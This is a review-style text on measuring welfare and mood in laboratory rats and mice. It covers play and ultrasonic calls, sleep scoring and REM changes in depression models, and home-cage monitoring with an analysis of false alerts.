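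Isolating rats before a play test mildly deprives them, so the test partly measures how strongly they react to missing play. *Animal play and animal welfare* (Held and Špinka, 2011) describes an experiment in which a wire mesh separated young rats but allowed some social contact. When the experimenters removed the mesh, the rats played more than usual, so they had missed play itself and not only company.

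Researchers can avoid isolation by filming groups in their home cage. *Adverse Social Experiences* filmed for an hour at the start of the dark phase and analyzed the 15 minutes with the most play. This saves a lot of scoring, but it can hide the difference between a group that plays for 15 minutes and one that plays for the whole hour. Scoring short samples spread evenly over the hour would avoid this.

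Bright light suppresses play, so laboratories test in darkness, red light or dim white light, and film with infrared cameras if necessary. A two-minute test would be too short. The juveniles in Burke's study took about a minute on average to start playing, so such a test would largely measure how quickly they settle down. After a brief isolation, most play happens in the first ten minutes.

### The case for play as a sign of good welfare

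Animals work for the chance to play, so play meets Mendl and Paul's definition of a reward. Held and Špinka describe an early experiment in which young chimpanzees pressed levers for food or for contact with a person. They worked as hard for play as for fresh fruit, and harder than for petting or ordinary chow. In another experiment, rats learned which arm of a maze led to a companion as quickly as they learned which arm led to food. They preferred a playful companion to a friendly one that a drug had stopped from playing.

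Working for something shows that an animal wants it, but not necessarily that it enjoys it. Drug studies suggest that rats do enjoy play. Morphine, which activates opioid receptors, makes rats play more, and the opioid blocker naloxone makes them play less. Play also increases opioid activity in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region. Morphine in this region makes rats lick their lips and paws more after tasting sugar, so opioids seem to contribute to the pleasure of both sugar and play. Nearly all of this evidence comes from social play in rats and may not apply to other species or to solitary play.

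Play is also one of the first things animals give up when conditions deteriorate. It costs energy and can usually wait, which is why some researchers call it a luxury behavior. Held and Špinka list many examples:

- **Hunger.** Young rats pinned each other about a third as often after 24 hours without food. Play in a free-living colony of rhesus monkeys fell 17-fold during a food shortage, and deer fawns that received 33% less milk played 35% less.
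- **Threat.** Rats play less when they smell a cat or have nowhere to hide.
- **Pain and illness.** Week-old lambs played less for at least three days after castration, and sick animals start playing again as they recover.

Inhibited play is also a core symptom of depression in children. Given these findings, a sudden drop in play is a good warning sign in young rats.

These studies are weaker evidence that more play means a better mood, because most of them compare a bad state with an ordinary one. Extra food more than doubled play in wild meerkats, but the meerkats may have been short of food before. Almost nobody has measured play in animals that were already doing very well, so it is unclear whether animals with good lives play more than those with adequate ones.

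In an Edinburgh thesis, *Methods of inducing and assessing positive experiences in juvenile male Wistar rats*, Hammond (2022) tested this more directly by trying to improve the mood of healthy young rats. Some rats received playful handling, and others heard recorded 50 kHz calls. After five days, both treatments had increased play in the home cage before the day's session. Rats that heard 50 kHz calls also played more during playback than rats that heard control sounds. Rats that were playfully handled one at a time drank more of a strong sugar solution than controls.

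These are the best results so far for play as a measure of positive states, but they don't establish that play measures mood. Play didn't increase after the sessions, and Hammond suggests that the rats may partly have been anticipating something good, which would be a pleasant but possibly short state. Rats also call when they are about to play, so play may have increased during playback because the recordings worked as an invitation, without first improving the listeners' mood.

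Playback doesn't always have such an effect. Kaufmann, Brecht and Ishiyama (2022), in *Tickle contagion in the rat somatosensory cortex*, let four rats watch another rat while a person tickled it. The observers called, and they jumped in response to the other rat's jumps. Audio and video recordings of tickling had little effect, and some observers slept through them. The rats may need to smell a live companion, or four rats and short recordings may have been too few to show an effect like Hammond's. The experiment also suggests that a playful mood can spread between rats, which is another reason to analyze cages or pairs instead of individuals.

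### When more play means worse conditions

Animals that have been unable to play often play more as soon as they can. Held and Špinka report that piglets from barren pens played more than piglets from enriched pens when both could enter a new area, and that calves galloped and bucked more after confinement. A researcher who tested the piglets only in the new area might wrongly conclude that barren pens are better. Observing the animals in their own housing for several days would reduce this risk, because a rebound in play should fade while a real improvement should last.

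Poor care early in life can also increase play. Kittens played more when researchers separated them from their mother or restricted her milk, and the less care a mother gave, the more her litter played. Young rats played more if their mother was underfed or pregnant again. One explanation is that poor care means the young will soon have to fend for themselves, so they benefit from playing while they still have protection and littermates. If so, the extra play helps them but isn't a sign that they are doing well.

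Play that serves a social purpose may not feel good to every animal involved. Bonobos play more just before feeding, apparently to reduce tension, and some animals use play fights to assert dominance. In such cases, a high play score could accompany social stress, particularly in an animal that is always on the defensive. Injury can also raise the score, as damage to parts of the olfactory system did in young rats.

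In all these cases, the amount of play depends on the animal's need and opportunity to play as well as on its mood. Comparisons are most trustworthy between rats of the same age and strain that had similar maternal care and equal chances to play beforehand. Even then, some rats play more than others in the same conditions, so a group's average is more informative than one rat's score.

Recording the kind of play as well as the total amount may add information about welfare. When rain was scarce, gelada monkeys in Ethiopia played less and replaced wrestling with less energetic play. Children with poor welfare may play alone or keep breaking off their play. Researchers could look for the same changes in rats by recording how long play bouts last and how often the rats reverse roles.

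In species whose adults rarely play, the absence of play in an adult is weak evidence of poor welfare. Held and Špinka think that spontaneous play in these adults is probably a sign that the animal is doing well, but its rarity makes it hard to study. Social play is a poor measure of welfare in mice of any age because they run and jump in play but seldom play-fight. Scores based on nape attacks and pins would be close to zero whether the mice were contented or miserable.

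Play may contribute to welfare even where it is a poor measure of welfare. St John Wallis, Mendl and colleagues argue in *From welfare indicator to welfare contributor* that play helps captive animals become more flexible and resilient. A cage that allows more play could therefore benefit rats later.

### Whether play and tickling evoke the same calls

If 50 kHz calls simply express enjoyment, rats should call similarly during play and tickling. To test this, Burke, Sergio Pellis and Marijke Achterberg recorded 30 young male Lister Hooded rats playing with unfamiliar partners and analyzed the 10 most playful and 10 least playful pairs. They also tickled 12 of the rats for three minutes each, letting the rat and the hand chase each other between bouts of standard tickling.

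Calls containing trills made up 77% of all calls during tickling and 70% during play, a difference that could be due to chance. The recordings contained no 22 kHz calls in either condition. But a tickled rat averaged 97.0 calls a minute, while a playing pair averaged 53.7. The number of calls didn't depend on the number of nape attacks or tickles in either condition, so a rat's call count can't replace a play score.

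The timing of the calls differed much more. During play, calls were most strongly associated with approaching, following, chasing and touching the nape, and most of these calls contained trills. During tickling, calls were most strongly associated with being pinned, and several of the strongest associations involved calls without trills, including flat calls. Earlier work with pairs in which one rat couldn't call had shown that the rat on top does most of the calling during play, so a tickled rat calls most in a position where a playing rat is mostly quiet.

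Burke concludes that tickling is enjoyable but isn't equivalent to play. She suggests that a tickled rat may repeat its calls because the hand, unlike a playmate, doesn't respond to them. This fits an earlier finding that rats call about twice as much when their partner is mute. Flat calls are a weak sign of enjoyment, so the results could also mean that rats like being pinned by a hand less than the rest of the session. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. It also doesn't show which rat was calling during play, and the two tests used different cages.

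Studies disagree on whether the rats that play most with other rats also respond most positively to playful handling by people. Burke cites a study in which the rats that played most with other rats weren't those that most liked playing with a hand. *Play and tickling responses map to the lateral columns of the rat periaqueductal gray* (Gloveli, Simonnet and colleagues, 2023) cites consistent findings that more ticklish rats are more playful. The disagreement may come partly from the definition of play, because Gloveli and colleagues' main test of play was whether a rat chased a person's hand. Experience also seems to affect social play and responses to tickling differently. *Effects of reduced kinematic and social play experience on affective appraisal* found that rats with less experience of play responded to tickling as positively as other rats. A laboratory interested in social play should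 therefore observe it directly.

### Play without a cortex

Rats can play without a cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain. Gloveli and colleagues cite experiments from the 1990s that showed this, and they describe the effects of extensive cortical damage on play as rather subtle. The cortex normally takes part, though. Kaufmann and colleagues found that cells in the cortical area that senses touch on the trunk responded when a person tickled the rat, and more weakly when the rat watched another being tickled. Since rats still play without a cortex, the basic control of play must lie deeper in the brain.

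Gloveli and colleagues looked for that control in the periaqueductal gray, which also gates calls. They first blocked the whole region in four rats with muscimol, a drug that silences nerve cells. The rats called less when tickled and chased the experimenter's hand less. They still called when the experimenter tickled their bellies, so they hadn't lost the ability to call. Lidocaine, an anesthetic, had similar effects in six other rats but also disturbed their movement, so those results are harder to interpret.

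The researchers then recorded 85 cells in five rats during tickling and hand-chasing. A tickled rat feels strong touch and moves relatively little, while a chasing rat runs without being touched, so a cell that responds strongly to both is more likely to reflect playfulness than touch or movement alone. Both activities strongly excited 16 cells, which were concentrated in the lateral columns that run lengthwise along each side of the region. Cells that tickling inhibited and chasing didn't affect were most common near the top.

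Arousal doesn't easily explain the activity of the strongly excited cells. When the researchers tickled rats on a raised platform in bright light, which makes rats anxious, these cells fired less. The median rate fell only from 11.1 to 9.2 spikes a second, but the upper quartile fell from 40.7 to 18.2. The cells also fired before and during calls, but leaving out the moments around each call barely changed most cells' response to tickling.

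Finally, Gloveli and colleagues gave rats a light-sensitive protein that let the researchers switch off cells in the lateral columns for ten seconds at a time. During these periods the rats called less when tickled and spent less time playing with other rats than control animals did. This is more direct evidence than the recordings gave that play depends on the lateral columns, but the social play test included only three rats with the protein. The overall test for a difference between the groups' responses to light was not significant (p = 0.089), although the comparison while the light was on was significant (p = 0.016).

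The periaqueductal gray also takes part in attack and escape, and it works with the hypothalamus, the amygdala and parts of the cortex during play. The experiments therefore don't show that enjoyment arises there. A rat could stop playing because it no longer wants to play, no longer enjoys it, or can't organize the movements. An affective bias test could help separate these possibilities. If rats were tickled with the lateral columns switched off and still preferred a cue they learned afterward, they probably enjoyed the tickling even though they called less.

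## Measuring sleep and its changes in depression-like states

Mice sleep for about half of the day, and a researcher can record their sleep without a handler, a playmate or a test. Chronic stress usually increases REM sleep and breaks up other sleep. However, many things that have little to do with mood also change sleep, so an unusual recording is better evidence that something is wrong than that the animal feels bad.

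### Waking, non-REM sleep and REM sleep

The standard method uses electrodes. A surgeon fixes small screws in the skull to record the electroencephalogram (EEG), the combined electrical activity of many brain cells, and puts wires in the neck muscles to record the electromyogram (EMG), the muscles' electrical activity. Bastianini, Alvente and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate discrimination of the wake-sleep states of mice using non-invasive whole-body plethysmography*, distinguished three states:

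- **Waking:** strong muscle activity and low-voltage brain waves.
- **Non-REM sleep:** weaker muscle activity and large, slow brain waves, mostly at 0.5 to 4 Hz (delta waves).
- **REM sleep:** limp muscles with occasional twitches, and low-voltage brain waves, mostly at 6 to 9 Hz (theta waves). REM stands for rapid eye movement.

The EEG looks similar in waking and REM sleep, so scorers rely on the muscles to tell them apart.

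A person or program scores a recording by dividing it into short epochs and assigning each one a state. Bastianini and colleagues used 4-second epochs, and 5.8% of the recording fitted none of the three states. Researchers then calculate the time in each state, the number and average length of bouts (unbroken runs of epochs in one state), and REM latency, the delay between falling asleep and the first REM sleep. They calculate these measures for the whole day, or separately for the dark phase and the light phase, when rats and mice sleep most.

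Researchers also measure the strength of slow brain waves during non-REM sleep, called delta power or slow-wave power. It rises after an animal has been awake for a long time, so it is a common measure of sleep need.

Two animals can have the same amount of REM sleep but very different sleep. Suppose two mice each have 60 minutes of REM sleep a day, mouse A in bouts of 60 seconds and mouse B in bouts of 20 seconds:

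| | Mouse A | Mouse B |
|---|---|---|
| Total REM sleep | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| True number of bouts | 60 | 180 |
| True bout length | 60 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Bouts scored with 30-second epochs | 60 | about 120 |
| Bout length scored with 30-second epochs | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |

The last two rows assume that the scorer assigns each epoch the state that fills most of it. A 20-second bout fills more than half of an epoch only two thirds of the time. Otherwise it is split between two epochs and the scorer does not count it. Each bout that remains counts as 30 seconds, so the total still comes to 60 minutes, but mouse B seems to have twice as many bouts as mouse A instead of three times as many. Bout counts are therefore comparable only between recordings scored with the same epoch length.

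### Automated scoring

Scoring sleep by hand is slow, and scorers disagree. Two automated programs need only one EEG channel. Smith, Milosavljevic and colleagues trained a neural network (*A deep learning software tool for automated sleep staging in rats*, 2025). Saevskiy, Suntsova and colleagues sorted epochs from rats or mice into clusters by their mix of frequencies (*Open-Source Algorithm for Automated Vigilance State Classification Using Single-Channel Electroencephalogram in Rodents*, 2025). *Neural network architectures and normalization techniques for automated sleep stage classification* (2026) examines how network design and signal scaling affect scoring.

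A program can score most epochs correctly and still measure fragmentation badly. In the mice that Bastianini and colleagues recorded, non-REM bouts lasted 170 seconds on average, or about 42 epochs. Scattered errors in 10% of these epochs would split one bout into about five. Real errors probably cluster at the edges of bouts, where they do less harm, but researchers should still check bout counts separately from overall accuracy.

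A program that learns from human scores can also learn the scorers' mistakes. *The pros and cons of using automated sleep scoring in sleep research* notes that rodent sleep cycles last about 10 minutes, compared with 60 to 120 in people, and that scorers often leave out very brief states. Stress can also change the brain waves that a program uses to recognize REM sleep. If a program trained on healthy rats relies on strong theta waves, it may miss REM sleep in rats whose theta waves are weak. Researchers should therefore check the program's scores by hand in animals from every group.

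### Recording sleep without surgery

Sleep can be inferred from movement or breathing using sensors outside the animal's body. A piezoelectric floor turns pressure into an electrical signal, so it detects the regular breathing of a sleeping mouse. A camera can record how long a mouse stays still. In plethysmography, a sensor measures the small pressure changes that breathing causes in a closed chamber. The figures below for the piezoelectric floor come from *Dual orexin receptor antagonism with lemborexant enhances microglial clearance of β-amyloid*, those for video from *Feasibility of applying a noninvasive method for sleep monitoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), and those for plethysmography from Bastianini and colleagues.

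| Method | Agreement with electrodes | Separates REM from non-REM sleep? |
|---|---|---|
| Piezoelectric floor | Sensitivity 89%, specificity 96% | Not directly; some software estimates it |
| Video, 40 seconds without movement | 94.4% and 95.1% in two mouse strains | No |
| Plethysmography | 90% of epochs | Yes |

High agreement on sleep versus waking doesn't show that REM sleep was scored accurately. Non-REM sleep makes up about 90% of a mouse's sleep, according to *Somatic Genetics Analysis of Sleep in Adult Mice*, so a scorer who labelled all sleep as non-REM would label about 90% of it correctly but miss every REM bout.

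The video rule works well for total sleep over a day. In one strain it missed about 44 minutes out of 13 hours. It is less reliable for a single hour, where its estimate could be anywhere from about 4 minutes too high to 7 minutes too low. It also can't detect sleep bouts shorter than 40 seconds, and it counts a mouse that is awake but motionless as asleep. The second error is serious in a mood measure, because being inactive but awake may be a sign of poor welfare.

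Piezoelectric floors are better at telling quiet rest from sleep. *A comparative study of sleep and diurnal patterns* explains that even slight head movements disturb the breathing signal. It is less clear whether the floors can identify REM sleep. *Deletion of the Circadian Clock Gene Per2 in the Whole Body* states that they can't distinguish sleep stages, but *Cell Type-Specific Contributions of UBE3A to Angelman Syndrome Behavioral Phenotypes* (2025) used newer software that estimates REM sleep from irregular breathing. Laboratories that rely on these estimates should check them against electrode recordings from a few of their own animals.

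In *A tool for high-throughput quantification of sleep-wake transitions*, Mannino, Lugo and colleagues (2026) use these floors to measure fragmentation by counting changes between sleep and waking in two-second steps. In 96 mice, females switched more often than males, especially in the light phase. The count would not show the difference between mice A and B if mouse B's REM bouts ended in non-REM sleep instead of waking. Vibration can spoil the signal, and the software may score an empty cage as sleep. The team therefore plots the sleep scores for each cage and uses a recording only if its scores form two separate peaks, one for sleep and one for waking.

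Plethysmography comes closest to electrodes. The two methods agreed well above chance (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.82), and REM bouts lasted 37 seconds by breathing and 38 by electrodes. But Bastianini and colleagues scored only 25 minutes per mouse, in a chamber of about one liter, and four of the 20 mice had no REM sleep in that time. Non-contact electric field sensors may be a less confining alternative. *Scoring sleep using respiration and movement-based features* (Kloefkorn, Aiani and colleagues, 2022) gives rules for scoring all three states from the breathing and body movements that these sensors detect.

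Implanted electrodes remain the most reliable way to measure REM latency or REM fragmentation. A floor sensor or camera is usually accurate enough for measuring total sleep and its distribution over the day, and it spares the animal surgery.

### REM sleep in people with depression and in stressed rodents

Researchers look for changes in rodents' REM sleep because depression alters it in people. Yasugaki, Liu and colleagues (2019) report in *Effects of 3 Weeks of Water Immersion and Restraint Stress on Sleep* that patients tend to enter REM sleep sooner, make more eye movements during it, and have less deep slow-wave sleep. These are differences between groups, and Potenzieri, Escelsior and colleagues (2025) note in *Sleep abnormalities in mouse models of depression* that no sleep feature has proved robust enough to improve the diagnosis of depression. Sleep features are probably no more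 specific to low mood in mice.

Potenzieri and colleagues reviewed 22 mouse studies that recorded sleep with electrodes. The table compares mice in depression models with controls and leaves out recordings made just after a single stressful event. Most of the models used chronic stress, and the others used breeding, a stress hormone or brain damage. A laboratory doesn't need to repeat these procedures to use sleep as a measure.

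| Measure | Studies | Result in the depression models |
|---|---|---|
| REM sleep over 24 hours | 8 | More in 7, no difference in 1 |
| REM sleep in the light phase | 8 | More in 2, no difference in 6 |
| REM sleep in the dark phase | 10 | More in 4, no difference in 5, less in 1 |
| REM latency | 5 | Shorter in 3, no difference in 2 |
| Length of non-REM bouts in the light phase | 5 | Shorter in 4, no difference in 1 |
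| Waking over 24 hours | 9 | Less in 5, no difference in 4 |

The increase in REM sleep over 24 hours is the most consistent result, but a researcher who recorded only the light phase would often miss it. The evidence on latency is weaker than it looks, because two of the three positive studies used the same line of mice, bred for immobility when hung by the tail. The mice also tend to sleep more overall, whereas people with depression tend to sleep less. Nearly all the studies used only males, and studies that found no change may have gone unpublished.

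In the most detailed of these experiments, Nollet, Hicks and colleagues (2018, *REM sleep*) exposed mice to nine weeks of mild, unpredictable stress and compared 46 measures. REM sleep had increased by the third day, while the coat deteriorated from the seventh day and nest building and grooming worsened only after three or four weeks. REM sleep was also among the measures that changed most. Total sleep didn't change, but non-REM sleep broke into more and shorter bouts.

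Such an early change could be a useful warning, but it also suggests that REM sleep responds to stress before a lasting low mood has had time to develop. Mice with a larger share of REM sleep also had poorer control of the stress hormone corticosterone. REM sleep may therefore reflect the state of the stress system more closely than how the animal feels.

Changes in REM sleep can outlast the stress in rats. Matsuda, Ozawa and colleagues (2021), in *Chronic antidepressant treatment rescues abnormally reduced REM sleep theta power*, recorded sleep in male rats about a month after two weeks of attacks by larger rats. The attacked rats still had more REM sleep, more REM bouts and a shorter REM latency than controls, and still avoided other rats. This is better evidence of a lasting state than a recording made during the stress, although each group had only four to six rats. In an earlier mouse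 study that Matsuda and colleagues cite, similar changes had disappeared within five days of the last attack.

### Why antidepressants make REM sleep hard to interpret

Matsuda and colleagues gave some of the attacked rats the antidepressants imipramine or fluoxetine for four weeks. REM sleep fell back toward normal and the rats became more sociable. The change in REM sleep may not reflect recovery, though, because virtually all antidepressants suppress REM sleep. Kostyalik, Vas and colleagues (2014) note in *Chronic escitalopram treatment attenuated the accelerated rapid eye movement sleep transitions* that drugs like fluoxetine do so under normal conditions too. In people the suppression starts quickly, while mood takes weeks to improve. A drug that did nothing for mood could therefore make a stressed rat's REM sleep look normal.

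Fluoxetine reduced REM sleep in the rats within a week, which fits a direct drug effect. Matsuda and colleagues didn't give antidepressants to unstressed rats, so they couldn't measure that effect separately. About 30% to 40% of the treated rats remained unsociable. If REM sleep fell as much in those rats as in the ones that recovered, the drop would reflect the drug and not the recovery.

Theta power during REM sleep was the only sleep measure that correlated with sociability (0.60 toward one strain of rat and 0.57 toward another). The amount of REM sleep didn't. The attacks had reduced this theta power, and it took a month of fluoxetine to recover.

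This result is promising but weak. The analysis pooled 16 control, stressed and treated rats, so differences between the groups could have produced the correlation even if theta power and sociability were unrelated within each group. The researchers also tested seven sleep measures, and neither p-value (0.013 and 0.020) is below the usual corrected threshold for seven tests, 0.05/7 ≈ 0.007. The direction of the change also differs between studies, since stress increased theta power during REM sleep in Nollet and colleagues' mice.

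Potenzieri and colleagues found almost no mouse studies that tested whether antidepressants correct the sleep changes in depression models. Such a study would need unstressed animals given the same drug and a measure of mood that doesn't depend on sleep, such as the affective bias test.

### More REM sleep without a loss of pleasure

Flinders Sensitive Line rats have more REM sleep than their comparison line even without chronic stress, according to *Repurposing Cholinesterase Inhibitors as Antidepressants*. But they gave more 50 kHz calls than other strains when tickled, and *Animal Models of Depression* describes their capacity for pleasure as normal. Because low mood should reduce enjoyment of rewards, these findings suggest that extra REM sleep does not necessarily indicate low mood.

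The rats' breeding offers a simpler explanation for their increased REM sleep. Researchers selected the line for sensitivity to a chemical that prevents the breakdown of acetylcholine, which helps to produce REM sleep. The selection could have increased REM sleep directly, without making the rats miserable, so their REM sleep isn't evidence about their mood. The line may still be useful for studying why sleep changes in people with depression, who are also more sensitive to drugs that mimic acetylcholine.

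### What else changes sleep

Different stressors can have opposite effects on sleep. *Sleep Disturbances and Depression Are Co-morbid Conditions* reports that immobilizing rodents increased both slow-wave and REM sleep, while electric shocks reduced total sleep and REM sleep. Even the same hormone, corticosterone, has had opposite effects. Mice given it for 28 days slept less in *Acute or Chronic Exposure to Corticosterone Promotes Wakefulness in Mice*, but mice given it in a study that Potenzieri and colleagues reviewed slept more. The effect of a single stressful event also varied with the time of day. It usually kept mice awake if it happened in the light phase, but tended to make them sleep more in the dark phase or around the change of lighting.

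Delta power is a poor guide to mood because it depends heavily on what the animal has just been doing. In Henderson, Vialou and colleagues' *Effects of Social Defeat Stress on Sleep in Mice* (2017), an attack kept mice awake for hours and then increased their delta power, much as any long period of waking would. Delta power also seems to depend on how intense the waking period was, so a rat that had played hard might sleep as deeply as one that had been attacked.

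Room conditions, health and age also affect sleep. Mice regulate their body temperature poorly during REM sleep and get less REM sleep in the cold, so separating a mouse from its cage mates could reduce its REM sleep just by removing their warmth. Infections usually increase non-REM sleep and reduce REM sleep. *Bright light treatment counteracts stress-induced sleep alterations in mice* found that chronic stress increased non-REM sleep and that bright light reversed the effect, so a difference in lighting between two racks of cages could hide a difference in stress. *Progressive sleep disturbance in various transgenic mouse models of Alzheimer's disease* warns against mixing mice whose ages differ by six weeks or more, because the disease can progress quickly and their sleep may differ.

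Poor sleep can also cause low mood. *Sleep deprivation affects memory function, depression and anxiety-like behaviours* (2025) analyzed 164 studies of rats and mice and found that sleep loss moderately worsened depression-like behavior. If noise in the animal room wakes the mice, their sleep may change first and their mood later. Yet a night without sleep often briefly improves the mood of people with depression, so even severe sleep loss doesn't always mean worse mood.

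Because of these influences, a researcher should record several full days before and after any change in the animals' conditions, and keep a control group under the same light and temperature. A lasting change in REM sleep that appears only in the treated group would then be good evidence that the new conditions affect the animals, though not that they feel worse.

### Whether sleep can show a good mood

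No sleep feature has been shown to indicate a good mood in rodents. Like most studies of play, the depression studies compare bad conditions only with ordinary ones. Cold, infection, electric shocks and antidepressants all reduce REM sleep, so less of it isn't a sign of happiness. Long, unbroken sleep is a more plausible sign of good mood, because a frightened animal wakes easily, but a sedative can produce it too.

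To test whether unbroken sleep is a sign of good mood, researchers could start with young rats that already live in good conditions. They could give half of them daily playful handling and keep the others awake for the same length of time, with similar exercise but no play. If the handled rats slept in longer bouts for days afterward, and the rats with the longest bouts also showed the strongest preference in an affective bias test, that would be some evidence for the idea.

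## Monitoring animals continuously in the home cage

Some of the sensors that record sleep also record waking behavior, and they can do this for weeks without anyone opening the cage. Home-cage monitoring has detected illness in mice before they lost weight or looked unwell. There is much less evidence that it detects mood. The most promising sign of low mood in mice is staying motionless with their eyes open, which researchers still score by watching the animals.

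### What each system records

Every system measures something simple, such as vibration or weight, and software infers the behavior from it.

| System | Measures directly | Software infers | Separates cage mates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted identity tags | Which tag is near which antenna, and when | Distance travelled, visits to places, time near other animals | Yes |
| Video | Images, in infrared at night | Posture and behavior, such as grooming | Unreliably, unless the animals have tags or marks |
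| Capacitance floor | Changes in a weak electromagnetic field | Movement and rest | No |
| Vibration floor | Vibration or pressure | Climbing, grooming, eating, immobility | No |
| Running wheel | Rotations | Distance and daily rhythm | Only with tags |
| Food and water sensors | Weight of food, or licks | Meals and drinking bouts | Only with tags |

An identity tag is a passive chip under the skin that transmits its number when the animal enters an antenna's field. In *Refining drug screening with automated home cage monitoring*, researchers injected tags into briefly anesthetized rats, let them recover for a week, and tracked them over a grid of 12 antennas. The tags also measured temperature under the skin. In *In vivo hyperphosphorylation of tau is associated with synaptic loss*, groups of 12 or 13 tagged mice shared a cage with four corner chambers. Each chamber admitted one mouse at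 a time, so researchers could match the licks recorded inside to individual mice. *eeeHive* describes a newer tag system that tracks group-housed animals in finer detail. However, an animal's position doesn't show what it is doing, so two mice detected at the same antenna could be fighting or huddling.

Video shows more of the behavior, but the software that scores it makes mistakes. The program HomeCageScan distinguishes up to 35 activities. In a comparison that Lewejohann and colleagues describe, it overestimated grooming in mice that groomed little. Another program agreed well with human scorers on total grooming time but not on individual bouts. Bedding and shelters block the view, and cage mates often look alike. *Of Mice and Mates* combined a camera with implanted tags to tell three unmarked mice apart.

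Floor sensors are the least intrusive option because the animal carries nothing and the sensors need no clear view of it. The platform in *Group 2 innate lymphoid cells drive inhibitory synapse formation* detects vibrations, and software uses them to infer seven behaviors, including rearing and drinking. A capacitance floor works with groups but, as *A systematic review of the development and application of home cage monitoring* notes, it can't supply data on individuals. This makes it less sensitive to a change in one animal. If one of three equally active mice becomes 30% less active, the cage's total activity falls by only 10%.

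Housing each mouse alone would solve this problem, but prolonged isolation affects rodents so much that it is unsuitable for modeling mental disorders, according to *A paradigm shift in translational psychiatry through rodent neuroethology*. For measuring mood in social animals, implanting tags is usually a smaller intervention than isolating them.

Food sensors can measure how much food a mouse takes, whereas a camera shows only that the mouse is at the food. *The SnackerTracker* (Mueller, Tir and colleagues, 2025) describes a device with £120 worth of parts that weighs a mouse's food continuously and distinguishes the amount taken from the time spent seeking food. Pellets crumble, so a loss of weight can overstate how much the mouse ate. The researchers tested the device on mice living alone. In a group, it would need tags to show which mouse had stopped eating.

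### From a recording to an alert

A laboratory that wants to use these recordings to find animals in trouble can proceed in five steps:

1. **Let the animals settle.** Khatiz, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time behavioral monitoring of C57BL/6J mice during reproductive cycle*, discarded the first day after moving mice to individual cages. Animals need longer after surgery.
2. **Record a baseline.** Each animal serves as its own standard, or each cage if the sensor can't separate animals. The baseline should cover several full day-night cycles. A female mouse's reproductive cycle lasts four to six days and changes her activity, and weekly cage cleaning does too, so one week is the minimum and two are better.
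3. **Choose the features.** A feature is a daily number such as distance travelled at night or food eaten. A few features chosen in advance are better than everything the software can produce, because each extra feature adds false alarms.
4. **Set a threshold.** The system sends an alert when a feature departs too far from its baseline.
5. **Have a person check.** Someone watches the recording, looks at the animal, and notes whether anything was wrong.

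A baseline also goes out of date as activity changes with age, so a baseline that is never updated will eventually trigger alerts for normal aging. But if the software updates it every week, it will miss a slow decline, because each week looks much like the last. Comparing each animal with healthy animals of the same age, sex and strain, as well as with its own past, reduces both problems.

### How many alerts would be false

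Suppose a laboratory monitors 100 healthy cages and checks 10 features per cage once a day. The features are independent and normally distributed, and an alert occurs when one is more than three standard deviations above or below its baseline. A healthy cage exceeds this threshold by chance with a probability of 0.0027 per feature, so the expected number of false alerts is

100 × 10 × 0.0027 = 2.7 a day, or about 19 a week.

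Now suppose that one cage is in trouble and that this changes one of its features. The other 999 features still produce about 2.7 false alerts. If the change is so large that the system always detects it, the laboratory gets one true alert among an average of 3.7, or 27%. Smaller changes give worse results:

| Size of the change | Chance of detecting it that day | True alerts as a share of all alerts |
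|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 16% | 6% |
| 3 standard deviations | 50% | 16% |
| 4 standard deviations | 84% | 24% |
| Very large | 100% | 27% |

On days when no cage has a problem, every alert is false. Staff who find nothing wrong after most alerts may stop taking them seriously.

Real systems could produce more false alerts than this calculation predicts, because it assumes that the laboratory knows each cage's normal average and variation exactly, and a week of recording gives only rough estimates. If the software calculates both from seven days of data, the chance of a false alert rises to about 3.1% per feature, or 31 false alerts a day. A 14-day baseline would reduce that to about 12 a day. Estimating the normal variation from many similar cages together would remove most of the excess.

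The calculation's other assumptions are also doubtful. Khatiz and colleagues found that their mice's activities weren't normally distributed, so extreme values may be more common than the calculation assumes. Features are rarely independent either. For example, feeding closely followed general activity in Mueller and colleagues' mice. Correlation doesn't change the average number of false alerts, but it concentrates them in fewer cages, so two alerts from one cage may not be separate evidence. A noisy repair in the corridor could also set off alerts in a whole rack at once. Comparing each cage with its neighbors on the same day would reveal this.

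Averaging over several days makes small, lasting changes easier to detect. If the days are independent, the standard deviation of a three-day average is smaller than that of a single day by a factor of √3, so a lasting change of 2 standard deviations becomes one of about 3.5. The chance of detecting it rises from 16% to 68%, and if the system checks only once every three days, false alerts fall to 0.9 a day. The gain is smaller if an animal's measurements are correlated from one day to the next. Three days is too long to wait when an animal may be in acute pain, but reasonable for a lasting mood. A laboratory could therefore use daily alerts for large changes and multi-day averages for small, lasting ones.

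### Inactive but awake

A mouse is described as inactive but awake when it is motionless with its eyes open and doesn't interact with its surroundings. Some researchers think this resembles the inactivity and withdrawal of people with depression. Trevarthen, Davy and colleagues (2025), in *Inactive but awake behaviour as indicating a depression-like state in mice*, studied this behavior in 62 female mice. Each cage held one black C57BL/6J mouse and one brown DBA/2J mouse, so observers could tell them apart without marking them. Sixteen pairs lived in fairly barren standard cages, and 15 lived in larger cages with a running wheel, shelters, a hammock and other objects.

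Observers in the room noted each mouse's behavior 24 times a day during the dark phase, four days a week for three weeks. They counted a mouse as inactive but awake if it stayed motionless with open eyes for at least 15 seconds. Mice in barren cages were inactive but awake in 2.2% of the observations in which they were visible, compared with 0.9% for mice in enriched cages (p = 0.003). The DBA/2J mice in barren cages accounted for most of the difference.

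About half of the pairs then changed housing. Over the next three weeks, the behavior increased 2.8 percentage points more in mice that had lost their enrichment than in mice that had gained it. By the eighth week the difference was 3.6 points, and both differences were statistically significant. Differences from mice that stayed in the same housing were in the expected direction but weren't significant after correction for multiple tests. The observers didn't know which cages had changed, but they could see whether a cage was barren or enriched, which may have influenced borderline decisions.

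The behavior is too rare to assess one mouse reliably from one day of observations. At 24 observations a day, a rate of 2.2% is about one sighting every two days. Even over the full three weeks, a mouse that was always visible would be seen doing it about six times in a barren cage and three times in an enriched one, so chance alone could reverse the order of two mice. At this sampling rate, the measure suits comparisons between groups over weeks but not daily alerts.

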